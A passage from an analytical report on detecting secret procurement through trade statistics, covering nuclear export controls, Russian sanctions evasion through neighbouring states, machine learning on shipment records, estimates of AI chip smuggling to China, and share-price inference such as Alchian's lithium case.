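Versino and her co-authors work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helps the IAEA analyse nuclear trade. They give the example of pressure transducers, which centrifuge plants use to measure the pressure of uranium gas. Export-control lists define the sensitive models in technical detail, but traders declare them under HS code 9026.20, which also covers ordinary pressure gauges. The European Union divides that code into three ten-digit codes, but its conversion table links the controlled transducers to all three, so even the longer codes don't separate them from other goods.

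A controlled item may fall under several customs codes, and a single code may cover several controlled items along with many harmless ones. Adding up the trade under every code linked to a control list will therefore probably give a large total made up mostly of ordinary goods.

Prices can narrow the search. Controlled transducers cost around $1,000, more than ordinary gauges but less than the most sophisticated instruments. Versino and colleagues examined two years of world exports to one unnamed country under the relevant trade code and kept only the months in which an exporter's average price was between $800 and $1,200. They suggest asking what goods were shipped in those months.

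The filter works well on single transactions and on months with few sales. It can fail in busy months because the statistics give only the average price. Suppose a country imports 10 controlled transducers at $1,000 each and 990 gauges at $50 each. The average is $59.50, so the filter excludes the transducers along with the gauges. A mixture of very cheap and very expensive instruments could also average $1,000 without including any controlled ones.

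### Missing imports

Coarse product codes matter less in mirror statistics, because these compare two countries' records of the same trade. The two figures rarely match exactly, partly because goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Importers also usually include insurance and freight in the value, while exporters don't, and customs offices tend to watch imports more closely because they tax them. An import figure slightly above the export figure is therefore normal, but one far below it needs explaining.

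In a 2004 paper, the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used shortfalls in reported imports to study tax evasion in China. For each product, they subtracted China's reported imports from Hong Kong from Hong Kong's reported exports to China, then compared the gap with the Chinese tax on that product. The gap grew with the tax rate, and a rate one percentage point higher went with about 3 percent more evasion. Freight costs, delays and clerical errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The gap was also larger when a similar product carried a lower tax, which suggests that importers were declaring some goods under the lower-taxed code.

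Those importers had to deceive only Chinese customs, so Hong Kong's figures were a fairly accurate benchmark. A buyer evading export controls has to deceive the exporting country, usually about where the goods are going. The exporting country then records exports to a country that never receives them.

### Exports lost in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned many exports to Russia. By December the bans covered all or part of 2,182 six-digit product codes, about two-fifths of the total. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) found that exports from the EU and Britain to Russia more than halved, while their exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by 50 to 252 percent. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move on to Russia with few checks.

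Those increases could have had an innocent cause, such as people and businesses arriving from Russia. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) therefore made three comparisons at once: sanctioned goods with other goods, the months after the sanctions with those before, and the three countries with the rest of the world. A general boom in Kazakhstan would raise imports of both sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, but the paper found that exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. The difference appeared within weeks of the sanctions and grew through the summer of 2022, with no sign of it before the war.

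Mirror statistics then showed that many of these goods had not arrived. From 2017 to 2021, the three countries' import figures had roughly matched the European export figures. In 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of exports a year had no matching import record. These missing goods made up about half of the increase in exports over the usual pattern. For one group of engine parts, the imports recorded by Armenia and Kyrgyzstan fell from 95 percent of the European export figure in 2021 to 17 percent in 2022. The simplest explanation is that trucks bound on paper for Central Asia or the Caucasus unloaded in Russia on the way.

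Incomplete records of trade between countries in the customs union could also explain the missing goods, but those records were incomplete before 2022 too, and the ratio of imports to exports fell just when the sanctions began. For sanctioned industrial goods, the ratio fell by about a further 30 percent compared with unsanctioned goods. In other neutral countries bordering the customs union, where border posts record goods leaving the union, the drop was only about a tenth as large. But unsanctioned goods went missing too, so some of the $2 billion may not have been sanctions evasion.

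Records that don't depend on mirror statistics support the same conclusion. Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2023) describes electronics shipments that passed through Latvian customs, supposedly on their way to Kazakhstan. In 71 of them, the goods were already under sanctions, and the customs papers gave no indication that the electronics had entered Kazakhstan. In *Escaping Protectionism*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner used individual Russian customs records and found substantial imports of goods that originated in sanctioning countries and arrived through intermediaries.

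The total is less certain. The Russian investigative outlet IStories estimates in *How Russia evades sanctions with a fake transit scheme* (2024) that $5 billion of sanctioned goods vanished on the way through Russia in 2023. That is about twice the economists' figure, but it covers goods bound for all of Central Asia and the Caucasus, while theirs covers only three countries.

Either way, this trade replaced only a small part of what Russia had lost. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries equalled about 10 percent of the fall in direct exports to Russia, though the share exceeded half for more than 230 product codes. European exports of portable computers to the three countries rose by $115 million, to $143 million, while direct exports to Russia fell by $49 million, so some of the extra computers must have met local demand or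 replaced computers that Russia used to buy elsewhere.

Russia found most of its substitutes in countries that had imposed no sanctions. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, calculate that these countries fully replaced the lost supply of a third of sanctioned products and two-thirds of the strategic ones. An analyst who tracked only Europe's exports to Russia's neighbours would have missed this supply, which was larger than the one smuggled through those neighbours.

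The diversion was easy to see partly because it was large for such small economies and began on a known date. A seed factory's orders would be small relative to the economy, and their start date would be unknown. Even before the war, the ratio of reported imports to reported exports for vehicle parts varied between 89 and 110 percent in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. If European exports of such a product were worth $100 million a year, the ordinary gap between the two records could change by about $20 million from one year to the next, so a hidden buyer diverting $5 million worth would not stand out.

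Evaders can also make both sets of figures agree. About half of the abnormal exports appeared as imports in the three countries. If a front company in Kazakhstan imports a machine and then sends it to Russia, the European and Kazakh figures match, and the only trace is the machine's onward shipment within the customs union. Mirror statistics work best for detecting goods that are never imported into their declared destination.

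### Searching shipment records

In *Red Flags at the Border* (2026), Chupilkin, Javorcik, Peeva and Plekhanov used machine learning to detect sanctions evasion. C4ADS, which traced the machine tools to Moscow, had already tried machine learning on shipment records in a joint project with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats.

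*Trick of the Trade* (Margolin, 2020) describes how C4ADS used shipping records to study Pakistan, which still buys abroad for its nuclear weapons program. C4ADS began with 55 Pakistani companies and organisations that the United States or Japan had publicly linked to nuclear purchasing. Analysts searched more than 4 million Pakistani shipment records and found 955 foreign suppliers that had sent goods to these 55. They then looked up the suppliers' other customers in Pakistan, which gave them a network of 3,080 Pakistani and foreign entities joined by 35,872 shipments.

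Sharing a supplier with a nuclear buyer is weak evidence, since a large manufacturer may have thousands of honest customers. The analysts therefore concentrated on 33 suppliers that had sold to at least two of the known buyers. They examined these suppliers' other Pakistani customers, including their purchases and addresses, and classed 46 unlisted companies as high-risk. Hong Kong firms had sent only about 1.5 percent of the shipments to the known and high-risk buyers, but nearly three-quarters of those Hong Kong shipments came from a small group of central suppliers. That gave investigators a short list of foreign firms to examine.

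During the research, the U.S. Department of Commerce restricted exports to at least six companies that C4ADS had rated as particularly high-risk, adding them to its Entity List. Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021), in *Signals in the Noise*, count this as a success for the method. They also mistakenly describe all 3,080 entities as "new entities of concern in Pakistan", but Margolin included foreign companies in that total and singled out only 46 Pakistani ones.

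Researchers on the joint project with NTI confirmed that product codes are too broad to find new suspects, and tried two kinds of machine learning instead. One model searched for companies already on government lists that appeared in the records under different spellings. It compared addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names, and roughly doubled the number of shipments that analysts could tie to listed companies. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, it flagged 46, which analysts checked in about an hour, finding only two false positives. They circulated a report on one ship's cargo within two days of its arrival, whereas Chupilkin and his co-authors relied on annual totals to find the missing exports.

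The other model, an autoencoder, could look for companies that were on no list. An autoencoder compresses each record into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the record from it. The engineers trained it on shipments with no reported connection to the country's weapons program, so it learned to rebuild ordinary trade accurately. It made larger errors on records unlike its training data, so analysts looked more closely at records with large errors. This produced 50 new leads from 4.3 million rows of data.

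One lead was a company about half an hour from an enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, bearings, valves and heat exchangers, but analysts found no trace of its business online or in company registers. It had no recorded trade with any known buyer, so analysts would have missed it by following suppliers. The Commerce Department later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

The department also added to the Entity List at least four companies that the autoencoder had flagged. The project's headline figure of at least ten listed companies includes six from the Pakistan study, so it doesn't mean that ten of the 50 leads proved correct. If all four were among the 50 leads, the confirmed share is 8 percent. The true share could be much higher, because governments can take years to list a company. The listings are also imperfect confirmation, because Arterburn and colleagues don't establish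 that the department learned of these companies from C4ADS, or that it would have missed them otherwise. Nobody counted the illicit buyers that the models overlooked.

All of this work started from a known program, and Margolin warns that unknown clandestine programs are probably much harder to detect. For India, where no government had published a comparable list of nuclear buyers, C4ADS had to use more than 40,000 public tenders to find companies that supplied nuclear sites outside IAEA inspection. A hidden machine industry would presumably publish no tenders, and investigators would have no list of its earlier buyers. Its orders for motors and bearings might also look so ordinary that an autoencoder would reconstruct them with little error.

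### False alarms in four million records

If one shipment record in 10,000 were illicit, as in the earlier example, a set of 4 million would contain 400 illicit records. The same test, which detects 90 percent of illicit records and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, would flag 360 illicit records and 39,996 honest ones. Less than 1 percent of the roughly 40,000 flagged records would be illicit. At the speed of the C4ADS analysts, who checked 46 records in an hour, one person would need about five months of full-time work to check them all. It would probably take longer, because confirming that a misspelt name belongs to a listed company is easier than working out what an unknown company does.

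The low false-alarm rate in that weekly batch doesn't contradict this. The model was meant to flag shipments involving listed companies, and at least 44 of the 6,179 shipments did, or about one in 140. A flagged shipment counted as a false positive only if no listed company was involved, so a correct match could still be a legal sale.

Analysts can get much better results by requiring a record to fail several tests. If each test is as accurate as the one above, and the tests make their mistakes independently of one another, the numbers are:

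| Tests failed | Illicit records flagged | Honest records flagged | Share that is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 360 | 39,996 | 0.9% |
| Two | 324 | 400 | 45% |
| Three | 292 | 4 | 99% |

Each test flags 90 percent of illicit records and 1 percent of legitimate ones, so each failed test multiplies the odds that a record is illicit by 90. But requiring a record to fail all three tests misses 108 of the 400 illicit records, compared with 40 for a single test.

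Real indicators are seldom independent. An honest trading firm may have no website, a rented address in a free-trade zone and suppliers in Hong Kong simply because it is small and new. Suppose 30 percent, rather than 1 percent, of the honest records that fail one test also fail the next. Two tests would flag about 12,000 honest records along with the 324 illicit ones, so fewer than 3 percent of the flagged records would be illicit.

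It therefore helps to combine tests that honest firms would fail for different reasons. A test for unusual prices on pressure transducers depends on the goods, while a test for suppliers shared with known nuclear buyers depends on the company's contacts. Margolin's supplier network already worked like a test of contacts, keeping 35,872 of more than 4 million records, or about 0.9 percent. A price test on those records would have covered far fewer honest shipments. The number of illicit shipments the network left out is unknown.

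### Withheld and false records

Governments can stop publishing trade data, as Russia did after the sanctions began. Economists worked around this by using figures from the countries exporting to Russia. Individual Russian customs records remained available for a while, but SITE, a research institute at the Stockholm School of Economics, could use them in its index of sanctions evasion only until mid-2023 (SITE 2026). Arterburn and colleagues expect some governments to restrict access or publish less detail. They recommend combining trade data with company registers and ship movements, which may be harder to manipulate.

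When a country withholds its trade statistics, its partners' figures can replace only part of them. Jung (2025) points out in *Watching Trade from Space* that no partner's record names the Russian port that handled a cargo. Partners that report whether goods travelled by sea, road or rail account for only a third of the value of Russia's recent trade in these statistics, and China, Japan and South Korea do not report this.

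Ship transponders, which broadcast a vessel's identity and position, can fill some of the gap. Jung found that transponder-based estimates of trade ranked 60 American ports in almost the same order as official statistics, with a correlation of 0.90. But a crew can switch a transponder off. At Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports, the transponder-based estimates fell by almost half after February 2022, while a separate measure of port activity hardly changed. Anyone relying on transponders alone would have greatly overestimated the fall in trade at those ports.

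Honest statistical offices also withhold data. Rules in the EU and several countries outside it treat a figure as confidential if it would reveal a single firm's business, such as the value of one shipment. This protects ordinary companies but makes secret programs harder to detect. Exports of a rare machine that only one company sells would be an ideal clue, but they are especially likely to be missing from the statistics.

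Gaps in trade data can look more suspicious than they are. In *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) applied several anomaly detection methods to UN figures for 2020 to 2024 and found exports whose destination was coded only as "unspecified". Bin Ramli interprets this as a deliberate way to make shipments harder to trace, and treats prices above $160 a kilogram as signs of money laundering. These are reasonable leads, but confidentiality rules can also leave a destination unspecified, and an error in a recorded weight can produce an absurd price. Confirming fraud would require the underlying invoices.

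### Checking a country's growth from abroad

Analysts can also use trading partners' export records to check a government's claims about its whole economy. A growing economy usually buys more from abroad, and its government can't easily alter the export figures of dozens of other countries. In 2013, John Fernald and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco used this method to test suspicions that China's economy had slowed more sharply in 2012 than official output figures showed. They found those figures consistent with other countries' reported exports to China and with Chinese electricity production.

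In *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019), Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel used trading partners' reported exports to China to judge which Chinese indicators best tracked economic fluctuations. A combination of eight indicators, including electricity, rail freight and retail sales, did well, and official GDP added little to it. After 2013, reported GDP growth became suspiciously smooth, while imports and the other indicators kept fluctuating. This is decent evidence that the official figures concealed some of the swings. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the economy, because the method compares changes, not levels.

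If a government were hiding an industrial expansion, imports would grow faster than reported output could explain, which is the opposite of the pattern Fernald's group looked for in 2012. Exchange rates, commodity prices and stockpiling also affect imports, so the hidden purchases would have to be large relative to total imports to stand out. China imports more than $2 trillion of goods a year, and a secret program that bought $1 billion worth would add less than 0.05 percent. The same program would add 5 percent in a country with $20 billion of imports. An analyst could improve the odds of detection by comparing only exports of machine tools or motors, but would then be relying on the HS codes again.

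Rising closure would weaken this check, as it would a material balance. If a machine industry doubles its output while its closure rises from 50 to 75 percent, it still buys the same mass of parts and materials, so its trading partners would report steady exports to it.

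## How many AI chips escape tracking?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025, perhaps 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The range of plausible totals is wide, which is discouraging because chips should be easier to track than almost anything else a hidden program might buy. An advanced AI chip costs about $30,000, very few companies can make one, and the United States restricts its export to China. By contrast, thousands of firms make motors and bearings, and most of their exports need no licence.

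Most estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent, and its newer B200 as more than two.

### A supply chain with few companies

Chipmakers print the finest circuits onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates CoWoS, the packaging process that joins a processor to its memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. (A big enough secret buyer might also affect its price.)

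In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that because there are so few plants, inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to the data centre where it is installed. If that failed, they say, governments could stop production altogether. They also think a secret plant could not make leading AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex to hide.

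These chokepoints are useful for counting chips but much less useful for locating them, because a manufacturer's records list the first buyer, which is often a server maker or distributor that resells the chips.

Foreign sales records also don't include the chips China makes for itself. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. That is 1 to 2 percent of the US figure, so foreign chips are still the main thing to track for now.

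### Diversion and resale

The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It puts the total number of AI chips smuggled to China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which is generally legal.

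Every chip smuggled into China has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user there, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each of these two points. For the first estimate, it listed diversion cases from indictments and news reports, leaving out those it knew had failed. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In the larger one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth arrived, but not whether the rest did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that seemed to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch treated both totals as unproven, so it varied the share that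 reached China in its simulations and discounted all the reports by about a fifth for possible inaccuracy.

Epoch then had to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Its central assumption was that journalists and investigators had found 25 percent of all smuggled chips, which means multiplying the known number by four. It considered rates from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper figure), which would mean multiplying by anything from ten down to 1.25. The 25 percent comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which seems a sensible place to start. Epoch also argues, reasonably, against going much lower, because catching a regular smuggler tends to reveal earlier shipments. Still, nobody has measured the rate for chips. This side of the model gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

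Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of both ranges, the market would handle 120,000 chips a year. Epoch also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which would raise the total to nearly 150,000. For 2025, it widened the range for the number of sellers and allowed for some much bigger ones, because the Financial Times had reported over $1 billion in sales within a few months. The median resale estimate for the two years combined was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

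Epoch combined the diversion and resale estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion because its cases come with specific quantities. An extreme draw from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other, so the combined range is narrower than either original. Very high draws also raise an average more than very low ones reduce it, which is why the combined median is closer to the resale figure despite the extra weight on diversion.

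The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, which is doubtful. Both estimates rely heavily on the same newspaper investigations, and five of the named cases appear on both lists. If that reporting is generally misleading, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. A cautious reader might use the full span of the two, from 180,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. This is more confident than its own 90 percent interval supports, because the interval starts at 290,000 and leaves about a 5 percent chance of a lower total.

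Capture-recapture, the method biologists use to count fish, can't replace the assumed detection rate here because the two lists aren't independent. Cases that one newspaper reported from both ends would appear on both lists, making the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

Even Epoch's published range spans a factor of 5.5, or about two and a half years' growth for a machine industry that doubled annually.

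### How far the estimates agree

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an estimate for 2024 alone. Its median is about 140,000 chips smuggled into China, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That would have been between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired that year.

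Besides using news reports, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of complete servers and 400 for individual cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may be advertising the same supplier's chips.

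An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure through 2025. Epoch sets the estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
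| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The medians are fairly close, but they confirm each other less than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch relied on CNAS for its 2024 range for the number of sellers and for most of its range for their sales. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, the error carries over into the other estimates.

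Much of the remaining disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch's count of chips is about 25% higher than the CNAS count, but its estimate of computing capacity is 50% higher because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Even an accurate count of smuggled chips would therefore leave their computing capacity uncertain.

### Tracing owners

Another approach is to subtract the AI chips with known owners from the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch's ownership data, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips belong to identified companies. (These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, because the total is close to the world capacity that Epoch's smuggling report implies.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, the data attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

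Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. This estimate is a judgement about how well further research would go, not a calculation. They treat it as a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

This limit is uncertain. The real maximum could be far lower, because the untraced chips may be spread among thousands of small firms that nobody has looked up. It could also be higher, because chips with a known owner, such as Megaspeed, can still go missing.

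Epoch had identified the buildings that house about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 percent, while ownership research had covered 78 percent by the same point. This suggests that locating chips takes considerably more work than identifying their owners. But Epoch was looking only for large facilities, so a government with access to company records could presumably locate many more.

### Missing chips and hidden data centres

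Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish two jobs for inspectors. The first is to account for how known data centres are being used, and the second is to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. If inspectors found a gap in the sales records, they would know that the second job was unfinished, but not where to look.

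Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. This is a simple material balance with unusually good figures on both sides. The unexplained chips may not all have gone to China. According to an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, so some of the 50,000 could have been waiting for installation. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

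More than a year later, the question was still open. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and that the Justice Department was also investigating. An outsider with only trade data has little chance of establishing where 50,000 units went if their manufacturer can't.

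The Supermicro indictment suggests a test that needs less access. Prosecutors say the company receiving the servers had nowhere near enough room to store or use them. Before any chips disappeared, an investigator could compare any large buyer's orders with the size of its data centres and the electricity available to them. The public might not learn the result for some time, though. According to Epoch, the indictment that made the allegations public came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to this buyer.

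Trade records show individual routes but very little of the total volume. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong or mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 450 chips, or a thousandth of Epoch's median estimate. Chinese government records showed universities and research institutes buying another 56 between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

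Unlike customs data, procurement documents name the final user. The New York Times, with help from C4ADS, searched more than 100,000 of them and found that some buyers were organisations already on the American Entity List for supporting China's military. The documents are good evidence of who wants the chips but poor evidence of quantity, since secret buyers are unlikely to publish tenders.

*U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some consignments of servers they suspected were bound for China. A tracker can show that a shipment was diverted and roughly where it went, which an invoice can't. But the authorities tracked only shipments already under investigation. To estimate the share of all exports that went to China, they would have to track a random sample. Reuters reported that the trackers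 were typically in the packaging, so they would no longer show where the chips were once someone unpacked them.

### Secret state programs

A state would have more ways than a smuggler to hide chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that sales records would nevertheless give some assurance against secret state projects, because even classified programs will probably have bought their chips through "traceable channels at some point in the supply chain". Under the proposed agreement, governments would get several years of records from chip and server makers and compare them with the clusters that owners had declared. Inspectors from other countries could check samples. The paper rates this method as very useful for international checks, even for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents.

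The first part of the argument is sound for foreign chips. Every Nvidia chip begins with a recorded sale, and no program can erase the manufacturer's copy of the record. But the same paper estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Those chips also went through traceable channels, and the trail ended at a reseller or a front company. Inspectors could learn from the records that chips were missing, and perhaps who had them last, but the high rating for small clusters seems too generous. A state could also use chips that one of its companies had bought openly, and an accurate sales record would then list the company instead of the actual user.

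Scher and colleagues would supplement sales records with inspections, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, and the history of the Khan network suggests that insiders could matter more than the paperwork. Today's smuggling also happens without any such agreement. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls has a small budget, and CNAS calculates that the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's annual spending on enforcement.

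The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much a state could hide even under much stricter controls. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 percent interval assumes that the United States also carries out its part competently. In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the agreement began then, China could hide between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them.

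Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The hidden 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the group's range, so it is a fairly cautious planning assumption. But the essay then says that at least 98.5 percent of China's own chips would be under inspection, which doesn't follow. Epoch's figures imply that China had only about 9 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025. If it still had that share and hid 1.5 percent of the world's chips, it would be hiding about a sixth of its own.

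Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips, 3 percent of world capacity, is double the top of the AI Futures range. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Epoch counts all chips smuggled over two years, including large quantities since reported in indictments and newspapers. Many of the buyers were ordinary companies, and selling these chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government could declare them under an agreement. The AI Futures estimate covers only what China could keep hidden from a government actively looking for it.

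Much also depends on what counts as "unambiguous". The United States had strong grounds to suspect Megaspeed long before anyone could prove where its chips were. A government willing to act on an unexplained shortfall of 50,000 chips could respond much earlier than one that insisted on finding them first, but it would sometimes punish an innocent company whose chips were in a warehouse.

### Tracking chips after the first sale

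CNAS proposes requiring exporters and later owners to notify the American government whenever a restricted chip is re-exported or changes hands, so that records would extend beyond the first buyer. It also proposes that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. Owners abroad would have to provide this proof periodically as a condition of buying more chips. If a chip went missing, its owner would miss a check within months. Investigators still wouldn't know where the chip was, but they would know which exporter had sold it and who was supposed to have it.

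The two changes would mainly stop the hidden stock of chips from growing, and would do little about chips that are already missing. Scher and colleagues point out that existing chips lack tracking software, that owners could decline to install it, and that a determined government could probably defeat it.

Stopping new shipments may be enough to contain smuggled chips. If smuggling had ended in 2025, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's median estimate would fall from 3 percent of world capacity to about 0.3 percent by 2029 in the AI Futures scenario, even if none of the chips wore out. Stopping shipments would do less to contain a seed factory that got through the same controls because the factory, unlike a hidden stock of chips, could keep growing without further purchases of anything it could make itself.

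## Can market prices reveal a secret buyer?

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out a secret ingredient of the hydrogen bomb from share prices. He worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military, and colleagues there who knew the answer weren't allowed to tell him. So he looked up which companies made the likely materials, got their share prices from a stockbroker, and found that only the Lithium Corporation of America's had soared. He wrote this up in a memo for his colleagues, and the head of RAND made him withdraw it. Lithium did fuel the bomb that the United States tested on 1 March 1954 in Castle Bravo, still its largest nuclear explosion.

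### Lithium shares

Alchian's memo is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed it as an event study, a test of whether a share price moved abnormally around a given event. He collected daily prices for 1953 and 1954 from the Wall Street Journal and compared Lithium Corporation with producers of the other materials Alchian had suspected:

| Company | Material | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
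|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +28% | +461% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | +20% | +62% |
| American Smelting and Refining | Thallium | +15% | +61% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | −5% | +64% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | | +2–3% | +43% |

Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48 percent, from $8.875 on the last trading day before the test to $13.125 on 23 March, then fell slightly.

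These prices don't fit Alchian's memories. In one account, he recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. He said he circulated the memo in January, the test followed in February, and the price then settled down. In a later interview, he recalled a jump from $2 to about $10 around September. In fact, the shares cost $3.50 at their lowest in September 1953 and $5.125 at the end of the year. They did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test, and they rose to $28.75 by the end of 1954. If Alchian wrote the memo in January, he had seen a rise to about $7.60 at most. He must have written it after the test if he had seen $13. Newhard says his results confirm Alchian's, but they confirm only that lithium stood out from the other candidates, not that investors anticipated the test as strongly as Alchian remembered.

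The inference also depended on having few companies to check. Alchian could ignore almost the whole stock market because physics had already narrowed the question to a handful of metals. March 1954 wasn't an exceptional month for Lithium Corporation, whose shares rose more in November 1953, January 1954 and June 1954. Suppose that one share in 50 rises by 28 percent or more in an ordinary month. Someone watching four companies would then get about one false alarm a year, and someone watching 1,000 would get about 20 a month.

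In 1952 Popular Science speculated that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954, a month before the test, the Wall Street Journal called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named the three companies that produced it. Some of the people who bought the shares in February and March may have been acting on that article. Others may have been attracted by the company's civilian business, since its profits for the first half of 1954 were almost double those of a year earlier.

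Lithium Corporation was also an unusually good company to watch. Its sales were only $2.3 million in 1953, and its shares were worth about $2.8 million in total at the end of that year, so government orders could transform it. Newhard left out American Potash & Chemical, which also produced lithium, because it made so many other chemicals. Secret purchases from a large, varied manufacturer, or from a company with no listed shares, would not be revealed by a share price in this way.

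The price of lithium itself was much less revealing. It rose from $1,870 a ton in 1953 to $2,200 in 1954 but stayed below its 1952 level because producers were expanding quickly. Investors expected future orders, and the company's sales did double in 1955 and again in 1956.

### Arms makers and embargoes

One company's shares can rise for many reasons, so a pattern across many companies and events is more convincing. *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) covers 153 listed arms makers and eight countries that were under United Nations arms embargoes at some point between 1990 and 2005, including Angola, Liberia and Sudan. It examines 18 sudden events during the embargoes, eight that made the fighting worse and ten that reduced it.

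When fighting gets worse, the share price of an arms maker that obeys an embargo should fall a little, because the embargo will probably last longer, while the share price of one that secretly breaks it should rise, because its customers need more weapons. The economists measured how much each share price moved over the three days around an event, then subtracted the movement they would have expected from the stock market as a whole.

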